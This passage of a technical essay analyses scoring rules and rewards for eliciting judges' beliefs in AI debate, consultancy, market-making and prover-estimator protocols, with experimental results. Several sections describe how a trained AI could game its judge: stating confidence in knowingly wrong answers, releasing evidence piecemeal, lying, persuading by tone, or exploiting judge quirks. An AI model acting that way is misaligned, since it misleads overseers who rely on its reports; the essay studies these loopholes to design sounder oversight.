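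Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, proposed paying with chances of winning a fixed prize instead. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the forecaster wins if her squared error is smaller. If she reports a probability p, her chance of winning is 1 − (1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − p² if it doesn't. Only two payments are possible, so anyone who prefers the prize to no prize should maximise her overall chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk. An honest report does this because her overall chance is her expected quadratic score plus 1. In their laboratory experiment, reported probabilities were closer to the correct figure under this binarised rule than under the ordinary quadratic one.

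The method needs a score with a lower limit, so a logarithmic score would first need a cap on its losses. The method also fails if the forecaster has a personal stake in the outcome. Hossain and Okui cite a proof that no scoring rule can elicit such a forecaster's belief unless the experimenter knows exactly how the forecaster values the outcomes. A judge who works for the company whose model she is grading might have such a stake.

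Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarised rule on undergraduates in Pittsburgh. They told each student the chance that a random draw had selected a red urn instead of a blue one, and then asked the student for that chance. The honest answer was in plain view. The prize was 8 dollars, and these were the odds for a student who knew that the chance of red was 80%:

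| Report | Chance of prize if red | Chance of prize if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

When students saw such figures, 41.5% of their reports were false. When the experimenters said only that honesty would maximise the chance of winning, 21.7% were false. When the true chance was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. False reports from students who saw the figures tended to lie between the true chance and 50%.

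Risk aversion doesn't explain this, because the students' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. The table suggests another reason, since moving from 80% to 70% lowers the overall chance by one point but adds 15 points in the case where the student would otherwise do badly. Some students wrote afterwards that they had stayed at 50% to secure a 75% chance in both cases. A calculator that worked out the overall chance for every report lowered the rate of false reports to 32.5% and removed the bias towards the centre, so at least some students had misunderstood the odds. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data in their *Replication Report* on the study and confirmed the bias.

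Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) reviewed the field in *Experimental methods* and found that asking people for their beliefs without incentives seems to work as well as using rather complex incentive schemes. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the binarised scoring rule took participants more time and effort than unpaid reporting and produced larger errors.

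Earlier studies that Danz and colleagues cite favoured incentives. Experiments that state the correct probability also leave people little to work out, whereas a debate judge has to read and weigh arguments, so a score could still improve her reports by making her read more carefully. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower practice of telling judges that honest reports score best and showing them the arithmetic only if they ask.

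Michael and colleagues showed their judges the scoring arithmetic in the bar chart. The judges' underconfidence below 90% in human debates is consistent with a pull towards the centre, but their overconfidence above 90% is not. The judges may have believed what they reported. Some may also have gambled because of the leaderboard, since a lucky run of 99% reports lifts a judge above rivals who reported honestly.

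### Reading a probability from a model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it gives every possible next token a probability. This allows a developer to obtain a model judge's p in several ways. The simplest is to ask for a number. Another is to ask for a verdict, "A" or "B", and read the probabilities the model gives to those two tokens. If the model's raw scores for them are l_A and l_B, the probability of A is

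e^(l_A) / (e^(l_A) + e^(l_B)),

which makes l_A − l_B the log-odds. A developer who can't see these internal figures can ask for the verdict many times, with some randomness in the model's replies, and count the votes.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han et al., 2025) compared these readings in 14 models, using 350 pairs of answers in which one was correct and the other subtly wrong. GPT-4o chose correctly about half the time and was overconfident on all three readings. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 39 points for the stated number, 45 for the token probability and 47 for the share of ten votes. The stronger judges of that time, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, were right about 77% of the time, with gaps of about 12 points for the stated number.

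Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tried a reading that bypasses the model's words. As a model works through a text it computes long lists of internal numbers, and a simple linear formula, called a probe, can turn them into an estimate of whether the verdict is right. They fitted the probe by minimising the Brier score on verdicts whose correctness they knew, without changing the judge. The table gives the average gaps between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, for two of their judges:

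| Judge and test | Stated number | Share of ten votes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, factual and technical tasks | 13.1 | 20.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 32B, factual and technical tasks | 10.8 | 13.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 14.5 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 10.7 | 19.8 | 5.9 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The probe was trained on tasks like those in the first two rows, but not on JudgeBench, the set of pairs that Tian and colleagues used. On JudgeBench, vote shares were overconfident for Llama and underconfident for Qwen, so no single correction for vote shares will suit every judge. RewardBench is easier, and judges are usually right on it, which makes high stated confidence look well calibrated and the probe's lower confidence look like an error.

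A correction that works for one kind of question may also fail for another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats this problem as separate from reward hacking, because it can arise even when nobody is training against the judge. If a developer calibrates a judge on mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and then uses it on essays, the developer needs some evidence that the calibration carries over.

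Another option is to train the judge. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's stated probabilities were overconfident. The model also sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants argued for the correct answer only half the time. They fine-tuned it on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts to match the verdicts and confidence levels of the original human judges. About a tenth of those verdicts may have been wrong. The tuned judge was more accurate and better calibrated in both debate and consultancy.

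Arnesen and colleagues trained the judge to write out a confidence figure, but they got the best calibration from the probability it gave to the token for each debater's name. A likely reason is that this kind of fine-tuning raises the logarithm of the probability a model gives to each token in its training examples. When the token is a debater's name, the model is in effect trained on a logarithmic score, with the human verdict as the outcome. It therefore does best when its probability for a name matches how often human judges would choose that debater. For the written figure, the model only learns to imitate the figures that people wrote down, including their overconfidence.

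Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that model judges often favoured an answer because of its position, whether first or second, and did so more in debate than in other formats. Showing every debate in both orders did not make the judges significantly more accurate on average, so the researchers recommend randomising the order. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict either made no difference to its performance or made it worse.

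### Votes and logarithms

In the 2026 experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, each reward was the share of eight votes that an answer received. If the judge votes for an answer with probability v, the share of n votes equals v on average, but a single share is noisy. With eight votes and v = 0.7, it typically misses by about 16 percentage points. These errors average to zero, so they mostly cancel when training combines rewards from many outputs.

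If the reward is the logarithm of the share, the errors no longer cancel. An answer gets no votes with probability (1 − v)ⁿ, which for eight votes is 17% when v is 0.2 and 43% when v is 0.1. The reward is then the logarithm of zero, which is undefined, or minus infinity in the limit. Log-odds have the same problem, and they are also plus infinity when the vote is unanimously in favour, which for eight votes happens 43% of the time when v is 0.9.

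Even without those cases, the logarithm of a noisy share is too low on average. Suppose that the share is equally likely to be 3/8 or 5/8. Its average is 0.5, but the average of the two logarithms is −0.73, and ln 0.5 is −0.69. A loss from overshooting downwards is larger than the gain from an equal overshoot upwards, because the logarithm is steeper at low values. Unless v is close to 0, the shortfall is roughly

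(1 − v) / (2nv).

With eight votes, the shortfall is about 0.06 at v = 0.5 and 0.03 at v = 0.7. Because it differs between answers, subtracting a constant won't remove it. Doubling the number of votes roughly halves the shortfall but doubles the cost of judging.

When a judge's chance v of giving a verdict is estimated from n votes, a logarithmic reward is biased, and no function of the vote count can remove the bias completely. The average of any such function is a polynomial in v, of degree at most n, and ln v is not a polynomial. The bias in a quadratic reward can be removed. The average of −(1 − share)², where share is the fraction of votes for that verdict, is lower than −(1 − v)² by v(1 − v)/n, and adding share × (1 − share)/(n − 1) to each reward corrects this exactly on average. A developer who can only count votes therefore has a practical reason to prefer a linear or quadratic reward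 to a logarithmic one. Using the token probability avoids the problem, because it gives the chance of each verdict directly.

### Whether the judge should punish lies

So far the aim has been to learn what the judge believes. Some people who think about debate doubt that honest beliefs make good rewards for debaters. A judge who reports her belief rewards an argument only to the extent that it changes her mind, and useful habits of argument may not change her mind until both debaters have learned them.

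Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of a long list of numbers, and the judge can only add two numbers at a time. A debater can support its total by stating the totals of the two halves, then of the quarters, and so on, until a disputed step is small enough for the judge to check. Early in training, both debaters make false claims all the time. The judge has no reason to believe either one's subtotals, so stating them earns little reward. Exposing an opponent's false subtotal also earns little, because the debater who exposes it probably has the wrong total too. If the judge later comes to trust one debater, she may dismiss its opponent's objections.

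The alternative is to require judges to vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie, as Michael and colleagues say the original debate proposal did. They dropped that requirement because their debaters sometimes misread the story while defending the correct answer, and judges could not always tell whether a statement was a lie. In at least one debate, the debater with the correct answer lied deliberately, thinking it would help. Michael and colleagues instead asked judges only for the probability that each answer was correct, and the judges still usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie.

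That reaction is consistent with honest reporting, because an exposed lie is evidence that the debater's answer is wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often debaters are caught lying when they are wrong than when they are right. Suppose that debaters make an exposed false claim in 20% of debates when their answer is correct and in 40% when it is wrong. Catching one then lowers an undecided judge's probability that the answer is correct from 50% to 33%. If skilled debaters almost never slip when they are right, and the rates are 2% and 60%, the probability falls to about 3%. An honest judge who knows the debaters' habits will therefore punish lies more severely as the debaters improve. Michael and colleagues likewise expect the norm of punishing exposed lies to become more useful with stronger debaters.

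This reply is weaker for the early stages of training, when both rates are high and the evidence is poor. The results of Arnesen and colleagues are relevant here because their judge had learned from people who were reporting beliefs. Training debaters against this judge raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points, so its probabilities were informative enough to learn from. But the judge was no more accurate after two rounds than after one, even though the debaters could answer each other only in the second round. Either the debaters, which were small models, refuted each other badly, or the judge gave refutation little weight. Either way, the reward had not yet produced the exchange of claim and rebuttal that the argument for debate depends on.

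A developer who wants to punish lies more heavily can have the judge flag them separately from her probabilities, then move a fixed amount of reward from the liar to its opponent. This keeps the game constant-sum and lets the developer set the size of the penalty explicitly. If the judge instead reports 1% for an answer she thinks is 40% likely to be correct, because its debater lied, she lowers her own expected score and makes her probabilities useless for any other purpose.

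## Rewarding the AI for leaving the judge with an accurate belief

A developer who knows the correct answer doesn't need the judge to catch lies. Under an accuracy reward, the AI receives the score S(p, outcome) instead of the judge, so a lie that misleads the judge lowers the AI's reward even if nobody notices it.

The AI's text affects this reward only through p, so the AI is in effect making a forecast through the judge. If the AI could bring her to any probability by choosing its words, it would maximize its expected reward under a strictly proper rule by bringing her to the probability it believes itself.

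### Why more information never lowers the expected reward

An AI rarely has that much control over a judge. More often it can only decide how much to tell her. Every proper scoring rule is defined by a convex function G, and if the judge is calibrated on what she reads, the AI's average reward on the answers to which she assigns probability p is G(p).

A vague text leaves the judge at 50%, while a detailed one leaves her at 80% half the time and at 20% the other half, depending on how the evidence turns out. Because G is convex, its average value at 20% and 80% can't be lower than its value at 50%. The expected logarithmic reward rises from −0.69 to −0.50, and the expected quadratic reward from −0.25 to −0.16. The same argument works for any evidence and any proper rule, as long as the judge weighs the evidence correctly. If she overreacts to it, her belief can end up less accurate than it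 was before she read the text.

The guarantee holds only on average. Genuine evidence sometimes supports a false conclusion, and an AI loses reward when it shows the judge such evidence.

Proper rules can still rank information differently. Suppose a clinical model can report only one of two tests, a scan or a biopsy, to a doctor who puts a diagnosis at 50%. The scan moves her to 20% or 80%, equally often. The biopsy proves the diagnosis a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves her at 33%. The expected logarithmic reward is −0.50 for the scan and −0.48 for the biopsy, while the expected quadratic reward is −0.160 for the scan and −0.167 for the biopsy. A model trained on the logarithmic reward would report the biopsy, and one trained on the quadratic reward would report the scan.

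The accuracy reward has a loophole if the AI also chooses the answer that the judge assesses. Under both the logarithmic and the quadratic score, G is 0 at both p = 0 and p = 1, so an obviously wrong answer, which the judge rejects with certainty, gets the same reward as an obviously correct one.

Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer can close the loophole. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method of this kind, in which the model states its own confidence in its answer and there is no separate reader. The method's inventors proved that it favours the most likely answer for a particular class of proper scoring rules. If an answer has a chance c of being correct and the model says so, its expected total reward under the quadratic score is c − c(1 − c) = c², which is highest for the most likely answer. Under the logarithmic score, however, the total is c + c ln c + (1 − c) ln(1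 − c), which is −0.19 at c = 0.5 and 0 at c = 0. A model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being correct would then do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state zero confidence in it.

### Training a model on its reader's forecasts

Band and colleagues avoided the loophole in 2024 by fixing the question in advance and scoring the reader's probabilities for its possible answers. They started from a small model, Llama 2 7B. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows, so they first taught the model to express doubt. They had it write many paragraphs on the same topic, and a larger model merged these into one, expressing confidence in each claim according to how many of the originals contained it. They then fine-tuned the small model on the merged paragraphs.

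Consulting people or a large model about every paragraph during reinforcement learning would have been too slow, so Band and colleagues trained a faster surrogate reader. One part of it listed the answers that the paragraph offered to the question, and another part gave each answer a probability, one at a time.

Because the surrogate assessed each answer separately, its probabilities didn't have to add up to 1, which broke the honesty guarantee. A paragraph that got the surrogate to give two rival answers 80% each would earn −0.22 if either was correct, while honest probabilities of 50% each would earn −0.69. If the probabilities are in the right proportions but add up to s, the reward changes by ln s whichever answer is correct. Band and colleagues therefore subtracted λ|1 − s| from the reward. For s above 1, the net gain is ln s − λ(s − 1), which is always negative if λ is greater than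 1. For s below 1, both terms lower the reward, so the best sum is 1 and the rule is strictly proper again. With λ = 0.5, the best sum would have been 2.

They also subtracted a penalty for text that the trained model was much more likely to write than the starting model was. This was meant to keep the model from drifting towards odd phrasings that raised its reward through errors in the surrogate. The penalty depends on the wording as well as the reader's belief, so it can outweigh a small gain in the reader's accuracy.

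The researchers tested the new model by asking people and a large model to forecast answers from its paragraphs alone. They compared it with a model of the same size trained on whether its paragraphs gave the correct answer. Readers of the new model's paragraphs were much better calibrated and at least as accurate. With simulated readers, this also held for biomedical and school science questions, although the training questions had been trivia. Readers were about as well calibrated as with GPT-4's paragraphs, even though GPT-4 got far more facts right, so a model can convey its uncertainty accurately even when its factual knowledge is limited.

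The researchers didn't compare average logarithmic scores, even though they had trained on them. If one reader gives the true answer a probability of zero, the average becomes infinitely bad.

They also had the models write biographies, a task not included in the training. The comparison model stated as fact that the racing-car designer Rory Byrne was British and born in 1949. The new model gave a 75% probability that he had designed cars for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". Byrne is South African, so the doubt was justified, but a reader who chose either country would still have been wrong.

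Later projects kept parts of this design. In *From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025), a reader model answers a set of questions after reading a long response, and the reward is the share it gets right. This rewards informative text but not accurately expressed uncertainty, since a reader who is 51% sure gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two rewards based on the accuracy of the text's own claims, without a reader.

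Other researchers have the model state the forecast itself. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the quadratic score matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. According to *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), strictly proper rules can give a model different training signals even though they all have the same best report.

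*AlphaBet* (2026) trains agents that look for information before they forecast, and it splits their expected shortfall into two parts. The information gap comes from what the agent failed to find, and the reporting gap comes from stating a probability that its findings don't support. Suppose full information would justify a forecast of 50% in half of cases and 90% in the other half, but the agent finds nothing that tells these cases apart. Its evidence supports 70%, but the agent reports 80%. Under the quadratic score, the information gap is 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.01. If a separate reader makes the forecast, her misreadings add to the reporting gap.

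### Paying for changes in belief

When several AIs write for the same judge, the developer has to divide the credit between them. Hanson's prediction markets suggest a way to do it, which is to pay each contributor the score of the judge's belief after its contribution minus the score before. If the belief moves from p₀ to p₁ and so on up to pₙ, the payments add up to

[S(p₁) − S(p₀)] + [S(p₂) − S(p₁)] + … + [S(pₙ) − S(pₙ₋₁)] = S(pₙ) − S(p₀),

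where every score is for the same outcome. Each belief in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last remain. However many contributors there are, the developer pays only for the total improvement.

Here is an example with the quadratic score:

| Contributor | Judge moves | Payment if the answer is correct | Payment if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% to 80% | 0.21 | −0.39 |
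| Ben | 80% to 60% | −0.12 | 0.28 |
| Cyd | 60% to 90% | 0.15 | −0.45 |
| Total | 50% to 90% | 0.24 | −0.56 |

When Ben's turn comes, the judge is at 80% and Ben can't change the score of that belief. He can affect his reward only through the belief he leaves her with, so he does best by leaving her at his own. If that is 60%, he expects a reward of 0.6 × (−0.12) + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.04. This is the squared gap between 80% and 60%, or the expected loss from the error he corrected.

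An AI that tells the judge nothing new gets no reward. If two AIs hold the same evidence, whoever speaks first gets the whole reward. But if each holds one of two facts that are useless separately and conclusive together, whoever speaks last gets it all, so both have a reason to wait. An AI that will speak again can also gain by misleading the judge and correcting the error later, if others make it worse in between.

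Language models have already traded in markets of this kind. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), researchers prompted some models to find the truth and bet on it, and others to find it and bet against it. The prompts told the models whether to bet honestly, so the payments didn't have to make them honest.

All these rewards can be calculated only once the true answer is known. A developer who can check only a random tenth of the answers can still use them by rewarding only that tenth, because this doesn't change each contributor's best choice. If nobody can check any answer, the reward has to be based on something other than the outcome.

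### Scoring the AI against the judge's belief

One substitute for the outcome is the judge's belief. The AI states a number r, the judge later states a belief p, and a scoring rule grades r as if p were the outcome.

With the quadratic rule the reward is −(r − p)². The AI doesn't know p in advance, but suppose that it expects p to have mean m and variance v. Its expected reward is

−(r − m)² − v,

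which is highest at r = m. With the logarithmic rule the reward is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). This is linear in p, so its expected value is

m ln r + (1 − m) ln(1 − r),

which is also highest at r = m. Both rules therefore elicit the AI's expectation of the judge's belief, and the truth doesn't appear in either formula.

Suppose an AI assigns an answer a 2% chance of being correct, but expects the judge's final belief to be either 60% or 90%, with equal probability. Its best statement is 75%, which gives an expected logarithmic reward of −0.56, compared with −2.94 for stating 2%. A developer can rely on the AI's best statement to match its own probability only if the judge, by the time she answers, has learned everything relevant that the AI knows and has weighed it properly.

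The two formulas create different incentives if the AI can influence the judge. Suppose it can leave her predictably at either 50% or 99%. Under the squared gap, it earns 0 either way. Under the logarithmic formula, it earns −0.69 at 50% and −0.06 at 99%, so it gains by making her certain, whether or not she is right. Subtracting the logarithmic score that a perfect prediction of p would have earned removes this incentive and keeps r = m as the best statement.

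### Market making

A prediction of the judge's belief would be more useful if it were about what she would believe after hearing every relevant argument. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed training a model to predict this. The model, called the predictor, estimates the probability that a human will answer yes to a question at the end of the procedure. A second model, the adversary, then writes an argument meant to change that prediction as much as possible. The predictor reads the argument and predicts again, and the cycle repeats until the predictions stop changing much. The human then reads all the arguments and answers the question. After training, the developer keeps only the predictor.

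The predictor's reward at each step depends on how closely its prediction matches the human's final belief, so it has the incentive just derived. The adversary's reward is the distance the next prediction moves, in either direction. If the adversary can't find an argument that moves a prediction, that prediction should already account for all the arguments the adversary could make.

Hubinger compares the adversary to a trader who can change the odds of an event and bet on it beforehand. At a price of 20 cents per dollar of winnings, a trader who raises the true chance from 20% to 30% expects to make 50 cents for each dollar staked. A trader who lowers it to 10% bets the other way and expects to make 12.5 cents per dollar. Moving a belief away from the side it already favours therefore earns more in this market, whereas plain distance gives the same reward for both moves.

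An adversary that is rewarded for how far each argument moves the prediction can plan ahead and earn more by releasing its evidence piece by piece, alternating between the two sides. If one argument moves the prediction from 50% to 90% and another moves it back, the adversary earns 0.4 twice, while under Hanson's rule the two payments cancel. Paul Christiano gave up on a similar scheme of Katja Grace's, which rewarded a liar for changing the listener's mind, because a liar could split information into ever smaller pieces.

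Hubinger responds by requiring a myopic adversary, which considers only the reward for its current argument. It should then reveal at once everything that pushes the judge's belief in its chosen direction. Hubinger thinks developers could detect planning across steps more easily than planning across whole debates. To deter lies, each new copy of the adversary could question the copy that wrote the previous argument, and earn reward by exposing a falsehood and reversing its effect.

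Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, doubted that training would settle on the truth. Suppose a human must judge how many of a large number of coins came up heads but can check only one coin at a time. She counts the heads she has seen and assumes that half of the remaining coins are heads. If the adversary always made the true count the predictor's best answer from the start, no argument would move the prediction and the adversary would earn nothing. The adversary can instead reveal randomly chosen coins, which keeps her final answer unpredictable and moves the prediction every time. Hubinger replied that this strategy isn't myopic in the required sense, because it relies on the adversary's effect on how the predictor has learned to predict. Shah asked how to train an adversary to ignore that effect, and Hubinger conceded that it was unclear whether the suggested methods would work.

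Even a stable prediction shows the developer only what the human would believe after hearing the arguments. Hubinger acknowledged that if false arguments persuade her more than true ones, a perfect predictor reports the mistaken belief she ends up with.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version by prompting models without training them. The same model played both roles and revised its own judgment up to nine times, with no human to predict. Qwen3 8B gained between 11 and 18 percentage points of accuracy on five tests, while gpt-oss-120b lost slightly on four of the five. The gain is measured from each model's first judgment to its last, so part of it may come simply from thinking again. No model earned any reward, so the results don't show how models would respond to the payoffs.

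### Prover-estimator debate

In some versions of debate, one debater splits a claim into smaller ones and its opponent picks one to attack. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* how a dishonest debater can exploit this. For example, a debater might claim that a huge number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. To support this, it divides the range of possible factors up to the square root into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that a factor exists, but neither can find it. The honest opponent therefore has to pick a part at random, and nine times out of ten that part contains no factor.

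In their protocol, the opponent, called the estimator, only has to state probabilities. It can say that exactly one part contains a factor and that each part is equally likely to contain it. Each of the ten smaller claims then has a 90% chance of being true, and the claim that all ten are true has a 0% chance. The debater making the claim, called the prover, now has to find a probability that is wrong.

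Each round begins with the estimator's probability e for the current claim. The prover declares a direction d, which is +1 if it considers e too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false among these. The protocol draws one combination at random according to those probabilities and works out whether the current claim would hold, setting o to 1 if so and 0 if not. The prover receives

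w · d · (o − e),

and the estimator loses the same amount. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims to examine next, and the estimator's probability for it becomes the new e. In the last round, o is a human's judgment. The weight w grows from round to round. Before all this, the prover also gets a small reward if a random draw from the estimator's opening probability matches the prover's answer.

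Payoffs that are linear in e, like this one, usually reward exaggeration, but here the prover discourages it by choosing its direction after seeing e. If the prover always declared +1, the estimator would lose least by saying 100%. When the prover can choose and o averages 70%, an estimate of 90% lets it declare −1 and gain 0.2 on average, and an estimate of 50% lets it declare +1 and gain the same. At an estimate of 70%, it gains nothing on average from either direction. The estimator's incentive to be honest depends on the prover knowing which side to bet on, because a prover that can't tell gains nothing on average.

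Before the last round, o comes from the estimator's later probabilities, so the prover is betting that the estimator will contradict itself. An estimator that lies consistently avoids losing these bets until the human's judgment arrives, but the growing weight makes the final loss larger than the earlier gains.

The method works only for arguments that small doubts don't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if changing the answer to each smaller claim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so has ρ = 4. A proof with ten indispensable steps has ρ = 10, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion. An honest prover may lose with such a proof, but a dishonest prover gains nothing from instability, so the protocol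 mostly errs by rejecting correct arguments. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability used in the original theorem.

For an argument with k levels of smaller claims, an honest prover that can answer all of them earns at least 1/ρᵏ⁺¹ on average. Against a suitable estimator, a prover that answers half of the questions correctly earns at most half that amount, plus an error that the estimator can reduce with more computation. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/256, while a single last-round bet can gain or lose almost 1. Training therefore has to average over many debates to detect the advantage of being right.

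In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models on a version of the protocol, using questions about long passages. They replaced the estimator's zero-sum reward with the quadratic score on each smaller claim, with larger models supplying the correct answers. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

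Guan and Hou attribute this failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their evidence is too limited to establish this, since their largest model had 8 billion parameters, their debates were shallow, and the models struggled to write sensible smaller claims. They recommend training the estimator on checked claims until its probabilities are reliable, and only then letting a prover bet against it.

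## What the AI earns for a small shift in the judge's belief

When nobody can check the answers, a developer can use a persuasion reward f(p) instead, but must still choose f. For some purposes, any increasing function will do. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made debaters more persuasive without training them. In their main experiments, a debater wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model selected the one it rated most persuasive. If each version leads to one predictable belief, every increasing f ranks the 16 versions in the same order, so the same version wins.

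Training is different, because one model has to handle every question. A habit such as opening with a long quotation may help on some questions and hurt on others, and training strengthens it if the gains in reward outweigh the losses. The function f sets the size of each gain and loss. It also sets how much belief counts relative to anything else that affects the reward, such as the deduction that Kenton and colleagues made in 2026 for words over a limit. Both effects depend on the slope of f, which is how much the reward rises when p rises a little.

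### Two percentage points at different beliefs

The table gives the slope of each reward and what the AI earns for raising the judge's belief by two points from each of three starting beliefs. The quadratic and spherical rewards are the scores those rules give when the answer is correct.

| Reward f(p) | Slope f′(p) | 2% to 4% | 50% to 52% | 96% to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p | 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
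| Logarithmic, ln p | 1/p | 0.693 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| Quadratic, −(1 − p)² | 2(1 − p) | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Spherical, p/√(p² + (1 − p)²) | (1 − p)/(p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2) | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 0.714 | 0.080 | 0.714 |
| Bare verdict (1 above 50%) | 0 except at 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying a reward by a constant scales its whole row, so the useful comparisons are within rows. With the plain probability, a two-point rise in the judge's belief earns the same everywhere. With the logarithm, it earns 18 times as much at the bottom of the scale as in the middle, and 34 times as much as at the top. The quadratic reward also falls by a factor of more than 30 from bottom to top, but most of that proportional fall is in the upper half. The log-odds reward is steep at both ends, so raising the belief from 96% to 98% earns as much as raising it from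 50% to 67%.

Suppose an extra paragraph would raise the judge's belief by two percentage points and add 0.03 to the AI's length penalty. On the scales in the table, a model trained on the plain probability should never write the paragraph. With the quadratic reward, it should write it only when the judge's belief is at 2%, and with the logarithm, at 2% and 50%. With log-odds, it should write it in all three cases. A developer who changes f without adjusting the penalty therefore also changes how long the arguments become, and on which questions.

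In a debate, when the judge's belief in the leading side rises from 96% to 98%, belief in the losing side falls from 4% to 2%. Under the logarithmic reward, the leading debater gains 0.021 and the losing debater loses 0.693, so the losing debater has far more reason to contest the shift. Under the plain probability and log-odds rewards, the gain and the loss are equal.

### The same evidence at different beliefs

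Percentage points are a poor measure of how much evidence an argument supplies, so it helps to measure the evidence in log-odds instead. If L is the judge's log-odds, then p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), and a small increase in L raises p by p(1 − p) times as much. The AI's earnings per unit of evidence are therefore

f′(p) · p(1 − p).

| Reward | Per unit of evidence | At 5% | At 33% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
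| Probability | p(1 − p) | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Logarithmic | 1 − p | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Quadratic | 2p(1 − p)² | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Spherical | p(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²)^(3/2) | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.003 |
| Log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When we measure shifts in belief by the evidence needed to produce them, the plain probability directs the AI's effort to toss-ups, although it appeared to reward all cases equally in the first table. The logarithm directs effort to cases the AI has nearly lost. Under the quadratic rule, the reward for a small amount of evidence is proportional to p(1 − p)², whose derivative is (1 − p)(1 − 3p), so it peaks when p is exactly one third. Under the spherical rule, it peaks at about 41%. With log-odds, the same amount of evidence earns the same reward in every case.

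Whether the AI should put effort into answers the judge thinks are probably wrong depends on whether it can change them. If the judge is calibrated, 95% of the answers she gives a 5% chance of being correct are wrong. A consultant assigned such an answer can only make it look better, and under the logarithmic reward it gains the most from evidence or rhetoric on these answers. The generator in the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues chose its own solution to each mathematics problem. When the judge's belief is 5%, a model with that freedom has a reason to find a better solution, and a reward that is steep at 5% pushes training towards the problems the model does worst on.

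### Persuasion without information

Some ways of moving a judge carry no information about whether the answer is correct. Suppose a confident tone adds two percentage points to whatever probability the judge would otherwise have stated. To get the same increase honestly from 50%, the AI needs a clue that is only 1.08 times as likely to turn up if its answer is correct as if it is wrong. From 2% or 96%, it needs a clue that is 2.04 times as likely. Tone is therefore most valuable, compared with evidence, when the judge is already nearly certain that the answer is right or wrong.

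On any one answer, f doesn't affect the choice between tone and evidence, because the slope f′(p) multiplies the gain from both. But f does determine how much training concentrates on each kind of case. The log-odds reward values a two-point shift most at both ends of the scale, where tone has its greatest advantage over evidence, and the logarithmic reward does the same at the bottom end. The plain probability gives tone no extra reward at either end. This assumes that tone adds a fixed number of points. If it adds a fixed amount of log-odds instead, it works like false evidence, and its advantage at the extremes disappears.

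Experiments show that models learn to persuade without informing. Elasky and colleagues found that when a model defended its own answer unopposed, the judge agreed with the answer more, whether it was right or wrong. Adding a critic helped in three of their five model pairings. In those three, the judge's approval of wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rejection of correct answers stayed about the same.

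Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant model with a reward based on the judge's plain probability. It won over the judge 36% of the time before this training and 50% afterwards, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained consultant used about 70% fewer quotations from the story, although this figure was noisy, and 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech repeated material from its first. The researchers also tested debaters and consultants with a judge that the models had not trained against. The correlation between success with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters but 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of the judge they trained against.

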